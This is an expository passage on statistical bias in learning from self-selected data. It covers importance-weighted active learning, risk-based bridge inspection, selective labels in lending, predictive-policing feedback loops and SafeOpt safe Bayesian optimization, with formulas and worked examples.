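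Pretrained language models can have this problem too, even though their pretraining might have helped them recognize the missing group. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) trained a small pretrained model to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a set of social media comments. The 50 positive examples in the starting set all targeted Muslims. After active learning with uncertainty sampling, the model found 2% of the hateful test comments that targeted other religions. Requesting labels for the comments least like those already labeled raised this to 55%, with no significant loss in the overall score.

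The result depends on the task. When Silcock and Löwe hid sports stories from a news classifier in the same way, almost every strategy found them, but on hate speech the uncertainty-based strategies found less of the missing material than random sampling. One of these strategies measured how much the model's predictions varied when random units were switched off, a method Kahn and colleagues' quadrotor also used as part of its uncertainty estimate. So disagreement inside a network is a weaker safeguard than disagreement among all the thresholds that fit the data.

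### Weighting each label by the chance of buying it

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, let the learner concentrate on informative examples and then correct for having done so. The learner goes through four steps for each new example $x_t$:

1. It computes a query probability $p_t$ from the example and everything it has seen so far.
2. It flips a coin that comes up heads with probability $p_t$.
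3. On heads, it buys the label $y_t$ and stores the example with weight $1/p_t$. On tails, it stores nothing.
4. It picks the model with the lowest weighted loss on the stored examples.

To estimate the loss of a model $h$ after $T$ examples, the learner adds up the weighted losses on the labels it bought and divides by $T$:

$$\hat{L}(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in B}\frac{\ell_t(h)}{p_t}$$

Here $B$ is the set of examples whose labels the learner requested, and $\ell_t(h)$ measures how wrong model $h$ is on example $t$. If $p_t = 1/4$, the learner requests the label a quarter of the time, and the example then counts four times. Its expected contribution to the sum is $p_t \times \ell_t(h)/p_t = \ell_t(h)$, the same as if the learner had requested every label. This holds even if the learner uses all its past results to set $p_t$, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the label.

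If $p_t = 0$, the example never appears, so no weight can correct for its absence. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the resulting estimate is too low by exactly the share of the loss that comes from the ignored examples. A learner that never asks about blocked-view crossings would therefore estimate its error rate at 0% instead of 5%, with or without weights.

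A very small $p_t$ is also a problem. The basic guarantee of Beygelzimer and colleagues assumes that $p_t$ never falls below some fixed $p_{\min} > 0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated loss of every model in a finite set $H$ is then within

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

of its true loss. In the worst case, the learner may need $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary learning does, which is 20,000 times as many when $p_{\min} = 0.01$. The requirement is still standard, and *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) also sets up importance-weighted active learning with a positive minimum.

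Beygelzimer and colleagues have a second method without a fixed minimum. It keeps all the models that have done nearly as well as the best one and sets $p_t$ to the largest difference in loss between any two of them on the new example. If they all make the same prediction, $p_t$ is zero, because the label couldn't help choose between them. This method finds the best model in the set, but it doesn't measure how much harm that model misses. If every remaining model wrongly rates Canal Street as safe, the learner will never ask about it.

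### When one label counts as 100

Suppose the delivery company gets 10,000 orders. Of these, 9,000 need only familiar streets, where 1 trip in 1,000 causes harm, and the robot always makes the trip. The other 1,000 need doubtful streets, where 1 trip in 10 causes harm. The robot makes each of those trips with probability 0.01 and otherwise declines the order. The company wants to know how often the robot would cause harm if it accepted every order. The true rate is 109 harms in 10,000 trips, or 1.09%.

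The log will hold 9,000 familiar trips with a weight of 1 and about ten doubtful trips with a weight of 100. The familiar trips add about nine harms to the estimate, and each harm on a doubtful street adds 100. The log will include one such harm on average, which makes the average estimate correct. But there is a 37% chance that it includes none, and the company then estimates a rate of about 0.09%, a twelfth of the true rate. There is also a 37% chance of exactly one, which gives about the right rate, and a 26% chance of two or more, which gives at least 2.09%.

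If the robot tries an action with probability $p$ and the action's harm rate is $\mu$, each opportunity adds a variance of $\mu/p - \mu^2$ to the sum, compared with $\mu(1-\mu)$ if the robot always tries it. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $p = 0.01$, the variance is 9.99 instead of 0.09, or 111 times as large. Most of this increase comes from having ten trips instead of 1,000, and no statistical method can make up for the missing trips.

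Heavy weights can also distort what a model learns. In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) demonstrate that a single heavily weighted outlier was often enough to distort a classifier, although they found it hard to construct data in which this happened reliably. They also point out that weighting restores a region's influence on the model but not the detail that more samples would provide. One trip with a weight of 100 stands in for a hundred trips on different streets, but it can't show which of those streets are dangerous.

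A common way to reduce the variance is to limit the weights. *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2019) analyzes a version that drops any example whose weight is above the limit. This makes sense when such examples are a tiny part of the population, and the method raises the limit as the data grow. But if the delivery company set a limit of 50, all ten doubtful trips would drop out, and its estimate would be about 0.09% every time. A safety team using this method would get a stable number by deleting its only evidence about the doubtful streets. The paper's method also collects more labels where past data are thin, which addresses the cause of the variance.

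Other work starts from a model's predictions and uses the weighted labels only to correct them. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, obtained valid confidence intervals in this way while collecting labels mostly where the model was unsure. The weak point is a case that the model gets wrong with confidence. If $f(X)$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\pi(X)$ the probability of buying the label, each case adds

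$$\big(Y-f(X)\big)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi(X)}-1\right)$$

to the variance, on average. A confident mistake makes the first factor large and $\pi(X)$ small. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, showed this on a survey about approval of a presidential candidate, where a poorly trained model made active sampling less accurate than sampling at random. They mix the two kinds of sampling in a proportion based on the model's estimated errors. With enough data, and if those error estimates are good, the result is at least as accurate as either kind alone.

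### Better estimates, but not always better networks

Training on an unbiased estimate of the loss does not always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues tested weights that remove the bias when a learner draws without replacement from a fixed pool of examples. The weights improved the trained model in linear regression, which fits a straight line. For Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over their parameters, the weights left performance about the same or made it slightly worse. On images of handwritten digits, they slightly but significantly increased the test loss of a network with about 80,000 parameters.

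They explain this by two biases that had been partly canceling out. An active learner picks hard examples, which pushes its training loss above the true loss. A flexible network also overfits, meaning it fits its training examples better than new ones, which pushes the training loss below the true loss. Linear regression overfits very little, so it improves when the weights remove the first bias. In a neural network, removing the first bias leaves the bias from overfitting with nothing to offset it.

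Later work supports the result more than the explanation. In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) used a type of network that overfits less and so should have benefited from the weights. They found no improvement across nine datasets, with 40 repetitions each. They suggest that the variance the weights add offsets the bias they remove, and argue that overfitting can't cancel a statistical bias in the way Farquhar and colleagues proposed. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports image-classification experiments that also cast doubt on weighting for deep networks, where its effect is strongest early in training. One likely reason is that a flexible network eventually fits nearly every training example, and multiplying a loss close to zero by 100 makes little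 difference.

The weights can still be used to test a finished model, as Farquhar and colleagues recommend. In their tests on fixed models, the weights removed the bias, and for the digit network they did so without adding variance. So a company with a neural harm model has more reason to use the weights for checking it than for training it. The company would need to have recorded the probability of every trip at the time, and none of those probabilities could be zero.

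### Buying labels by the cost of a wrong decision

Uncertainty sampling treats all mistakes as equally bad. When some are far worse than others, it seems sensible to request a label only when it could prevent a serious mistake. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (Hughes, Bull and colleagues, 2022) studies this approach for monitoring structures such as bridges. A classifier infers the structure's condition from sensor readings, and a program decides whether to repair it. Before each decision, the program can send an engineer to find out the true condition. It does so when the expected benefit of knowing it is greater than the cost of the inspection.

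The first dataset was synthetic, with 11,997 readings and four conditions: undamaged, minor damage, significant damage and critical damage. An inspection cost 7, a repair cost 30, and being in the critical condition cost 75. Structures had some chance of getting worse at each step. With these costs, the right choice is to wait when damage is significant and repair when it is critical.

Suppose the classifier has narrowed the condition down to these two, and let $q$ be the probability that the damage is critical. Given the paper's costs and rates of decay, waiting has an expected value of $-11-64q$ and repairing has an expected value of $-20.05-0.8q$, so repair is the better choice when $q$ is above about 14%. Knowing the condition is worth $54.15q$ below that point and $9.05(1-q)$ above it. An inspection costs 7, so it is worthwhile only when $q$ is between about 13% and 23%. At 50%, where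 uncertainty sampling gives inspection the highest priority, the program should repair without inspecting.

This narrow band makes the labels very unrepresentative. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, an engineer sent out at those values of $q$ will find significant damage about four times in five. Over 1,000 runs of the experiment, significant damage peaked at about 80% of the labels, compared with about 25% under random inspection. Hughes and colleagues argue that risk-based learning suffers more from sampling bias than ordinary active learning, because the readings that matter for a decision are often only a subset of the informative ones. Their experiments don't test this claim, since they compare risk-based learning only with random inspection.

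At first, the program made better decisions than one that inspected at random, but its decisions slowly got worse as it bought more labels, and eventually random inspection did better. Hughes and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the classifier estimating how common each condition is from the labels the program bought. They describe the loss as small, but a safety team would not expect extra inspections to make its decisions worse.

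The second dataset has 3,932 readings from the Z24, a Swiss highway bridge that researchers monitored for a year and damaged in stages before its demolition. Decisions again improved quickly and then declined a little. The program rarely inspected the bridge in its most damaged state, because that state was so costly that repair was clearly right.

Other classifiers, which learn only the boundaries between conditions, avoided the decline on both datasets and needed fewer inspections. On the bridge, however, they were poor at distinguishing early damage from advanced damage. This didn't affect their decisions, since both kinds of damage called for repair, but it shows that a classifier can lead to good decisions while estimating harm poorly. If the owner later had money to repair only one of two damaged bridges, the classifier might not identify which was worse. Another remedy, guessing the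 labels of readings that nobody had inspected, prevented the decline on the synthetic data but made decisions worse on the real bridge, where the data didn't have the bell-shaped distribution that the method assumed.

The most worrying effect was on readings unlike anything in the log, which the original classifier tended to assign confidently to whichever conditions had few labels. If those conditions are harmless, the program could classify an unfamiliar kind of severe damage as a sound structure and not request an inspection. The boundary-based classifiers treated unfamiliar readings as uncertain, which triggered an inspection.

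### When the only way to get a label is to risk the harm

An engineer can inspect a bridge without making it collapse, but the delivery robot may only be able to find out about a street by driving down it, so uncertainty has the opposite effect on its choices. Uncertainty sampling makes a learner more likely to try whatever it is unsure about, while the cautious formula that Kahn and colleagues used makes the robot less likely to try it, because the formula adds the uncertainty to the estimated risk. An active learner neglects the cases it is sure about, so its confident mistakes can last, whether they are false alarms or missed dangers. The hot stove effect preserves a cautious agent's false alarms because the agent neglects the cases it fears or doesn't know.

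Importance weighting could correct for the cautious agent's choices only if the agent had some chance of trying every action. Farquhar and colleagues describe an easy way to arrange this for any selection rule, which is to ignore the rule with a small probability and choose at random. A random choice of document wastes a label at worst, but random choices will sometimes send the robot down streets that its harm model rates as dangerous, and some of those streets will be dangerous.

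Making the probability very small doesn't avoid the damage if the company wants a precise estimate. For a rarely tried action, the standard error of the weighted estimate, as a fraction of the true harm rate, is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T p \mu}}$$

where $T$ is the number of opportunities, and $Tp\mu$ is the number of harms that the trials are expected to cause. An estimate with a standard error of 50% therefore costs about four harms, and one with a standard error of 10% costs about 100. Lowering $p$ spreads these harms over more opportunities without reducing their number.

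The company can instead set the probability to zero for any street it considers too dangerous to test. The weighted estimate then covers only the streets the robot may use, which is enough to judge a policy that stays on them. It leaves out Harbour Street, which the model wrongly flags as dangerous. If the company later wants to open Canal Street to the robot, it can't estimate the danger there by reweighting the old log.

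## Lending and policing: learning only from the cases a model selects

A lender finds out whether people repay only by lending to them, so its records cover only the applicants it judged safe. A police department that sends patrols where a model predicts crime has the opposite problem, because it discovers crime mostly in places the model rated as dangerous. Both organizations retrain their models on what they find, but this data won't correct the lender's model when it overestimates the risk of rejected applicants, or the police model when it underestimates crime in places with few patrols.

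### Loans nobody made

Selective labels are outcomes that a decision-maker observes only for the cases it selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains what a model trained on such labels estimates. Let $X$ be what the lender has recorded about an applicant, $Y$ whether that applicant would default, and $D=1$ a decision to lend. The lender wants $P(Y \mid X)$, but its data give $P(Y \mid X, D=1)$, the default rate among similar applicants who got a loan. The two can differ if loan officers also used information missing from the data, such as an interview. The lender has no data for estimating the second quantity for types of applicants it always rejects.

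Such applicants can be very common. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644, or 16%, ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. Of the rejected applications, 180,903 came from people with credit scores below 660, that year's minimum. Importance weighting can't recover their outcomes, since their probability of selection was zero. If LendingClub had granted every application, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% (if everyone it rejected had repaid) to 89% (if none had).

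One way to fill in the missing outcomes is to trust the people who chose which cases to pursue. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. Their method labels a kind of call low-risk if workers almost never investigate it. In partly synthetic data, where the workers were right by design, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on calls that workers confidently dismissed, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal the problem. The method assumes that experts who agree are correct, but experts can also agree because they share a prejudice.

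### Retraining on the accepted

A lender's model can also change the people it judges. Someone who gets a loan and repays it ends up with a better credit score, and applicants adapt to whatever the lender rewards. Performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, studies models that influence their own data in this way. A model with parameters $\theta$ produces a population $D(\theta)$, the lender retrains on that population, and the new model produces another population. This repeated retraining may settle at a stable point, which is a model that fits the population it produces better than any other model would. (Some other model might still do better on the population that it would produce.)

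Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable point if the population reacts weakly enough. Each round then multiplies the distance to that point by at most

$$\eta = \frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model, $\beta$ how strongly the gradient of the loss reacts to a change in the data, and $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves.

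The proof assumes that the lender sees every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of how badly retraining can go wrong when the lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepted. Applicants come in two kinds, $x=-1$ (90% of them) and $x=1$ (10%), and all of them would repay. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and some maximum $B$. It estimates the chance of repayment as $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, and the lender accepts anyone with $\theta x \ge 0$. The population doesn't react to the model.

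If the lender saw every outcome, the average loss would be

$$0.9\,\ln(1+e^{\theta}) + 0.1\,\ln(1+e^{-\theta})$$

This rises with $\theta$, so retraining would set $\theta=0$. Everyone would get an estimate of 50%, and the lender would accept everyone. But if the lender starts with any $\theta$ above zero, it rejects 90% of applicants, and its log contains only applicants with $x=1$, all of whom repaid. The loss on that log is $\ln(1+e^{-\theta})$, which falls as $\theta$ grows, so retraining raises $\theta$ to $B$.

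With $B=5$, the model gives the accepted group a 99.3% chance of repaying and the rejected group 0.7%. Its average loss is 0.007 on its own log and 4.5 on the whole population, where $\theta=0$ would give 0.69. The next round produces the same log and the same model, so the lender never observes anything that would correct its false alarms about the rejected 90%.

The model in this example is unusually rigid because it applies whatever it learns about one group in reverse to the other. Adding a constant to the model would avoid that, but the log would then provide no evidence about the rejected group, so many different estimates for that group would fit equally well.

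### Assuming the worst about the rejected

Valdrighi and colleagues keep the rejected applicants in the training data and guard against the worst outcome they might have had. Suppose the lender knows that a rejected applicant's chance of repaying, $\alpha$, lies between $l$ and $u$. Let $\ell_0$ be the model's loss if the applicant defaults and $\Delta$ the amount by which the loss changes if the applicant repays. The expected loss, $\ell_0 + \alpha\Delta$, is a straight line in $\alpha$, so it is largest at one of the two limits. The method uses a smooth function that is always above that maximum:

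$$\bar{\ell} = \ell_0 + \ln\left(e^{l\Delta} + e^{u\Delta}\right)$$

Accepted applicants keep their real outcomes. "Worst" means worst for the model's accuracy, not that everyone defaults. A model is penalized for rejecting someone with great confidence because that person might have repaid.

In the two-point example, a lender that knows nothing about the rejected group must use $l=0$ and $u=1$. Minimizing the worst-case loss then gives $\theta \approx 0.11$, which is far closer to the correct value of 0 than $B=5$ is. But the lender still rejects 90% of applicants, because it rejects anyone with a negative score, however close to zero. If it knew that at least one in nine of the rejected applicants would repay, the same calculation would give $\theta=0$, and it would accept them all.

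The guarantee is about the distance between models. For logistic regression, a single round of worst-case retraining differs from retraining with every outcome by at most

$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-O)(u-l)\big]$$

where $O$ is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones, and $R$ is the largest size of an applicant's feature vector. The gap therefore depends on how many people the lender rejects and how little it knows about them. If $\kappa$ is the largest gap that can arise in one round, the model's distance from the stable point is eventually at most $\kappa/(1-\eta)$. With $\kappa=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$, that is 0.2. The theorem assumes unlimited data and doesn't prove that the model settles down. It also doesn't limit the number of defaults, and as the two-point example shows, two models can be very close and still treat most applicants differently.

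To narrow the limits, the lender can assume that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, differing by at most $L_x$ per unit of distance between them. If accepted applicants of some kind repay 80% of the time and $L_x=0.15$, a rejected applicant two units away has between a 50% and 100% chance of repaying. Neural harm models also rely on similar cases having similar outcomes, and $L_x$ quantifies that assumption. But the lender can't learn $L_x$ from its own log, because two repayment curves can match for every accepted applicant and differ for the rest.

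The lending experiment simulated 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The starting scores and repayment rates came from American credit data, and the scores then rose or fell depending on the model's decisions. The training objective also penalized differences in average score between Black and white applicants. When the method was given the true $L_x$ of 0.15, the average gap between the limits shrank to about 0.08, and the method ended closer to the stable model than any other method that lacked full outcomes. Training on accepted applicants alone did worse, and adding data from earlier rounds barely helped.

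Valdrighi and colleagues also tried to estimate $L_x$ by accepting 2,000 applicants at random, and got 0.287, almost twice the true value. With this estimate, the distance to the stable model rose from 0.21 to 0.36, but the average loss rose by only 0.001, so the method did not need an accurate value in this simulation. Getting the estimate still required making 2,000 loans. By the end of the main experiment, the limits for rejected applicants averaged 16% and 24%, so most loans to them would have gone bad.

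### A fairness check with the same blind spot

Lenders may also want to know whether creditworthy people in different groups have the same chance of getting a loan, which researchers call equality of opportunity. A lender that checks this using only the people it accepted will always find perfect equality, because everyone in that sample got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, simulated lending over 10,000 steps to see how learning algorithms perform without the outcomes of rejected applicants. Four methods that lacked these outcomes ended with gaps of 0.30 to 0.41 between the two groups' acceptance rates, even though two of them were designed for long-term fairness. A method with access to every outcome ended with a gap of 0.05.

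Their own method reached 0.03 without that access. It predicts the missing outcomes, uses importance weights to estimate how wrong those predictions are, and steers the lender toward accepting enough people to keep the weights moderate. The theory requires that everyone has some chance of acceptance. A variant that rejected everyone with an acceptance probability below 25% violated this requirement and still reached 0.05. Accepting riskier applicants earned the lender less, though. Its funds started at 1,000 and averaged 1,246, compared with about 1,625 under the four methods that missed the gap.

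### Patrols drawn from an urn

A lender at least knows which outcomes are missing, but some datasets don't record that information. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes medical datasets that count patients without a test result as healthy. If doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, a model trained on such data will underestimate women's risk and may recommend even fewer tests for them.

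Police records can have the same flaw, because police don't discover crime on streets they don't patrol. PredPol, a commercial program for planning patrols, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, so that each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate nearby. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the objection that seismographs detect earthquakes wherever they happen, while patrols find crime only where they go.

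*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn of balls marked A or B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area marked on it. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball with the same letter is added to the urn. The mix of balls is the model's estimate of where crime happens, and the goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

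Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to either area, and the urn starts with one ball of each kind. The first discovery is equally likely to be in A or B. If it is in A, the urn holds two A balls and one B ball, so the next discovery is in A with probability 2/3, and after that with probability 3/4. The chance that the first three discoveries are all in A is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

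and it is the same for B. In half of all runs, then, the first three discoveries come from a single area, which will now get 80% of the patrols. If the officer had tossed a fair coin each morning, this would happen in only a quarter of runs.

The split eventually settles at a random value unrelated to crime. If the urn starts with one ball for each area, every long-run split is equally likely, so one run in five ends with at least 90% of patrols in one area. If it starts with 60 A balls and 40 B balls, the long-run share for A is typically within five points of 60%, so an old imbalance in the records tends to last, whatever caused it.

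If crime rates differ at all, the share of patrols in the area with more crime tends to 100%. This happens even if the rates are 10% in area A and 11% in area B, where giving B 52% of patrols would match the crime. But the model approaches this limit very slowly. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, an urn with 100 balls for each area would need about 14,000 more discoveries before B got 60% of the patrols, and trillions before it got 90%. If the urn started with 90 balls for A and 10 for B, B would need hundreds of billions of discoveries to get as many patrols as A. For areas with similar crime rates, the starting record therefore matters far more than the limit.

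Patrols concentrate on one area faster when the areas' crime rates are further apart or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of being deleted each round. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols moved toward sending the officer only to the first area, although sending the officer there 57% of the time would have matched its share of the crime.

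The officer keeps returning to areas with bad results, so the errors that go uncorrected are dangers missed in neglected areas. The urn model makes this worse because it counts discoveries without dividing them by the number of visits. An area that gets nine times as many patrols as another will look nine times as dangerous, even if the two are equally safe.

### What resident reports change

Residents also report crimes, and they do so whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues give reports a weight $w_r$ and discoveries a weight $w_d$, with the two adding up to 1. If both track the true crime rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, area A's share of patrols tends to

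$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - \lambda^*\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{w_r(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}{w_d(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)}$$

where $\lambda^*$ is A's true share of crime and $\kappa$ here measures how strongly reports outweigh the difference in discoveries. The table gives the resulting share for B, the area with more crime.

| Crime rates in A and B | Share of patrols in B that matches crime | No reports | Reports weighted 10% | Reports weighted 50% |
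|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52% | 100% | 62% | 54% |
| 10% and 30% | 75% | 100% | 95% | 82% |

Even a few reports prevent complete concentration. With equal weights, the error almost disappears when crime rates are similar but remains noticeable when they differ a lot. Ensign and colleagues point out that predictions would be most useful to a department when the rates differ a lot.

These figures assume that residents report crime equally reliably everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Akpinar and colleagues that dropped this assumption in a simulation of Bogotá. Models trained only on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims rarely report crimes, regardless of how much crime there was.

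### Throwing away discoveries

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data without changing the prediction program. After a discovery, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball belongs to the other area. If A's share of balls is $x$, the probability of adding an A ball on a given day is $x\lambda_A(1-x)$, and the probability of adding a B ball is $(1-x)\lambda_B x$. Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, so new balls arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$, and the urn converges to the true ratio of crime rates.

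If 90% of patrols go to area A and the crime rate is 10% in both areas, the uncorrected urn gains an A ball on 9% of days and a B ball on 1%. The correction reduces both rates to 0.9%, which means discarding 82% of discoveries. Importance weighting by patrol rate would keep them all, but both methods need some patrols in every area. If crime reports also update the urn, the correction applies only to discoveries.

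Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm by simulating a year of patrols in Oakland 300 times. Without the correction, the predicted split varied widely from run to run and didn't converge to the true one. The corrected predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the true split. The simulation assumed that an officer's discoveries reflect the true crime rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their solutions may not work if that assumption fails.

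Insurers face a similar choice in deciding which claims to investigate for fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) proves that an insurer can update its model by Bayes' rule as if it had picked claims at random, provided that fraud depends only on the recorded features of a claim. The model can still fail to reach the truth if the insurer investigates only the most suspicious claims, because it keeps seeing the same kind of claim. In the paper's simulations, insurers using this common strategy could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, while those that picked claims at random, with probabilities proportional to estimated risk, appeared to learn it correctly. An insurer that randomizes wastes some investigations and annoys some customers, whereas a lender that randomizes has to make bad loans.

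### Simulated cities and a real police department

The best-known evidence of a feedback loop in policing comes from simulations. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed Oakland drug-crime records into PredPol's published algorithm and found that it would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighborhoods, although surveys show similar rates of drug use across races. A news report in the AI Incident Database notes that the study didn't examine predictions police had used, and that few independent reviews of such predictions exist because predictive-policing companies haven't released their raw data.

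Los Angeles police ran a randomized trial in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received maps with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet on a side. An algorithm of the kind PredPol uses chose the boxes on some days and a crime analyst chose them on others, and the officers didn't know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between the two kinds of days in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but recorded crime there rose almost as much. Arrests per crime were about the same on both kinds of days in two divisions. In the third, they were lower on algorithm days, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

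This result doesn't contradict the urn model, because the trial left out the part that drives the loop. The algorithm used residents' reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and no arrest data. Both kinds of days also drew on the same growing crime record, so a slow drift in that record would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues add that they had no data on stops and searches, and that the trial can't show whether arrests were already biased under the analysts. PredPol's founders carried out the study, according to the same news report.

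Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in eight settings, using Baltimore's crime records, to compare PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime has been densest. The simulated residents reported 40% of crimes in half of the settings and none in the others. PredPol's patrols detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings, and they were usually spread more fairly. But their distribution across neighborhoods became more unequal over time in all eight. Patrols also became more unequal in six settings with hot-spot maps based on the past month and in three with maps based on the past year. So replacing the algorithm with a map of past crime wouldn't remove the loop, although using a longer period of records seems to slow it down.

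The direction of the bias depended on which crimes PredPol used. Patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but mostly toward White neighborhoods when it used all crimes. The drift could also pause or reverse when the pattern of reported crime changed, unlike the steady concentration in the urn. But Semsar and colleagues had to treat the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so any distortion from past policing would carry over into the simulation's measure of true crime.

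Neither the urn model nor the Baltimore simulation accounts for patrols preventing crime. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by a statistically significant average of 7.4% at typical patrol levels on algorithm days. Patrols therefore change the harm they are used to measure, as loans change credit scores in performative prediction. If recorded crime falls in a heavily patrolled area, the patrols may be preventing crime, or the model may have overestimated the area's risk. To find out which explanation is right, the department would have to keep patrols away from some areas its model rates as dangerous.

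## SafeOpt and its successors: enlarging a safe region from inside

Lenders and police departments can test their models by sometimes acting against the models' predictions, but such tests are hard to justify where a wrong guess could immediately injure someone. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries only actions that it can already certify as safe, and uses the results to certify similar untried actions. Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune quadrotor controllers, train robots and adjust the electrical stimulation of patients' brains, according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024).

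Bayesian optimization looks for the best setting of a system in few trials by keeping a statistical model of the results so far and using it to choose the next trial. Suppose the delivery company wants to tune how sharply its robot corrects its steering, on a scale from 0 to 10. At low settings the robot drifts, and at high settings it swerves and may tip over. After each test drive at a setting $x$, the company computes a steadiness score, which equals the true score $f(x)$ plus measurement noise. It wants the setting with the highest true score, but it must never test a setting whose true score is below a threshold $h$, here 0.

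### Gaussian processes

SafeOpt models the unknown function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of settings follow a joint normal distribution. The engineer supplies a kernel, $k(x,x')$, which specifies how strongly the scores at two settings go together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

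where the length scale $\ell$ controls how quickly the connection fades with distance.

After $t$ tests with scores $y_t$, the model gives an estimate $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$ for every setting, tested or not:

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}y_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}k_t(x)$$

The vector $k_t(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each tested setting, the matrix $K_t$ holds the kernel values between each pair of tested settings, and $\lambda$ is the assumed noise variance.

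With one almost noiseless test, the formulas reduce to $k\,y$ for the estimate and $\sqrt{1-k^2}$ for the standard deviation. Suppose the robot scores 1.2 at setting 3, and the length scale is 1. The model estimates 1.06 at setting 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.47. At setting 4 it estimates 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.80. At setting 5 it estimates 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.99, almost what it was before the test.

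The scores don't appear in the formula for $\sigma_t$. Unless the engineer changes the kernel, the model's uncertainty depends only on which settings the company has tested, so a run of surprising results won't increase it.

### One step of SafeOpt

SafeOpt needs two things from the engineer at the start. One is a safe set, which may contain a single setting that is known to be safe. The other is a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how much the score can change per unit of distance between settings. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

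1. It computes a lower and an upper confidence bound on the score of every setting.
2. It adds a setting $x'$ to the safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set has a lower bound of at least $h + L\,|x-x'|$.
3. Within the safe set, it looks for settings that could turn out to be the best, and for settings where a good result would certify something new.
4. Of these, it tests the one with the widest gap between its bounds.
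5. It updates the Gaussian process with the result.

Suppose $L$ is 0.5 and the lower bound at setting 3 is 1.0. The score can't fall below 0 within two units of setting 3, so SafeOpt certifies everything from 1 to 5. If a test at 5 gives a lower bound of 0.7, the safe set extends to 6.4. If a test at 6.4 gives a lower bound of only 0.1, it extends only to 6.6. The steps shrink as the robot gets less steady, so the company learns roughly where the danger begins without going there. If settings 8 to 9 were also safe, with a dangerous stretch in between, SafeOpt would never reach them. Its guarantee is only to find the best setting it can reach safely.

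Like uncertainty sampling in active learning, SafeOpt tests the settings whose outcomes are most uncertain, but only inside the safe set. This weakens the hot stove effect. A setting with a wrongly low estimate stays uncertified for a while, but tests at neighboring settings can raise its lower bound until it qualifies as safe.

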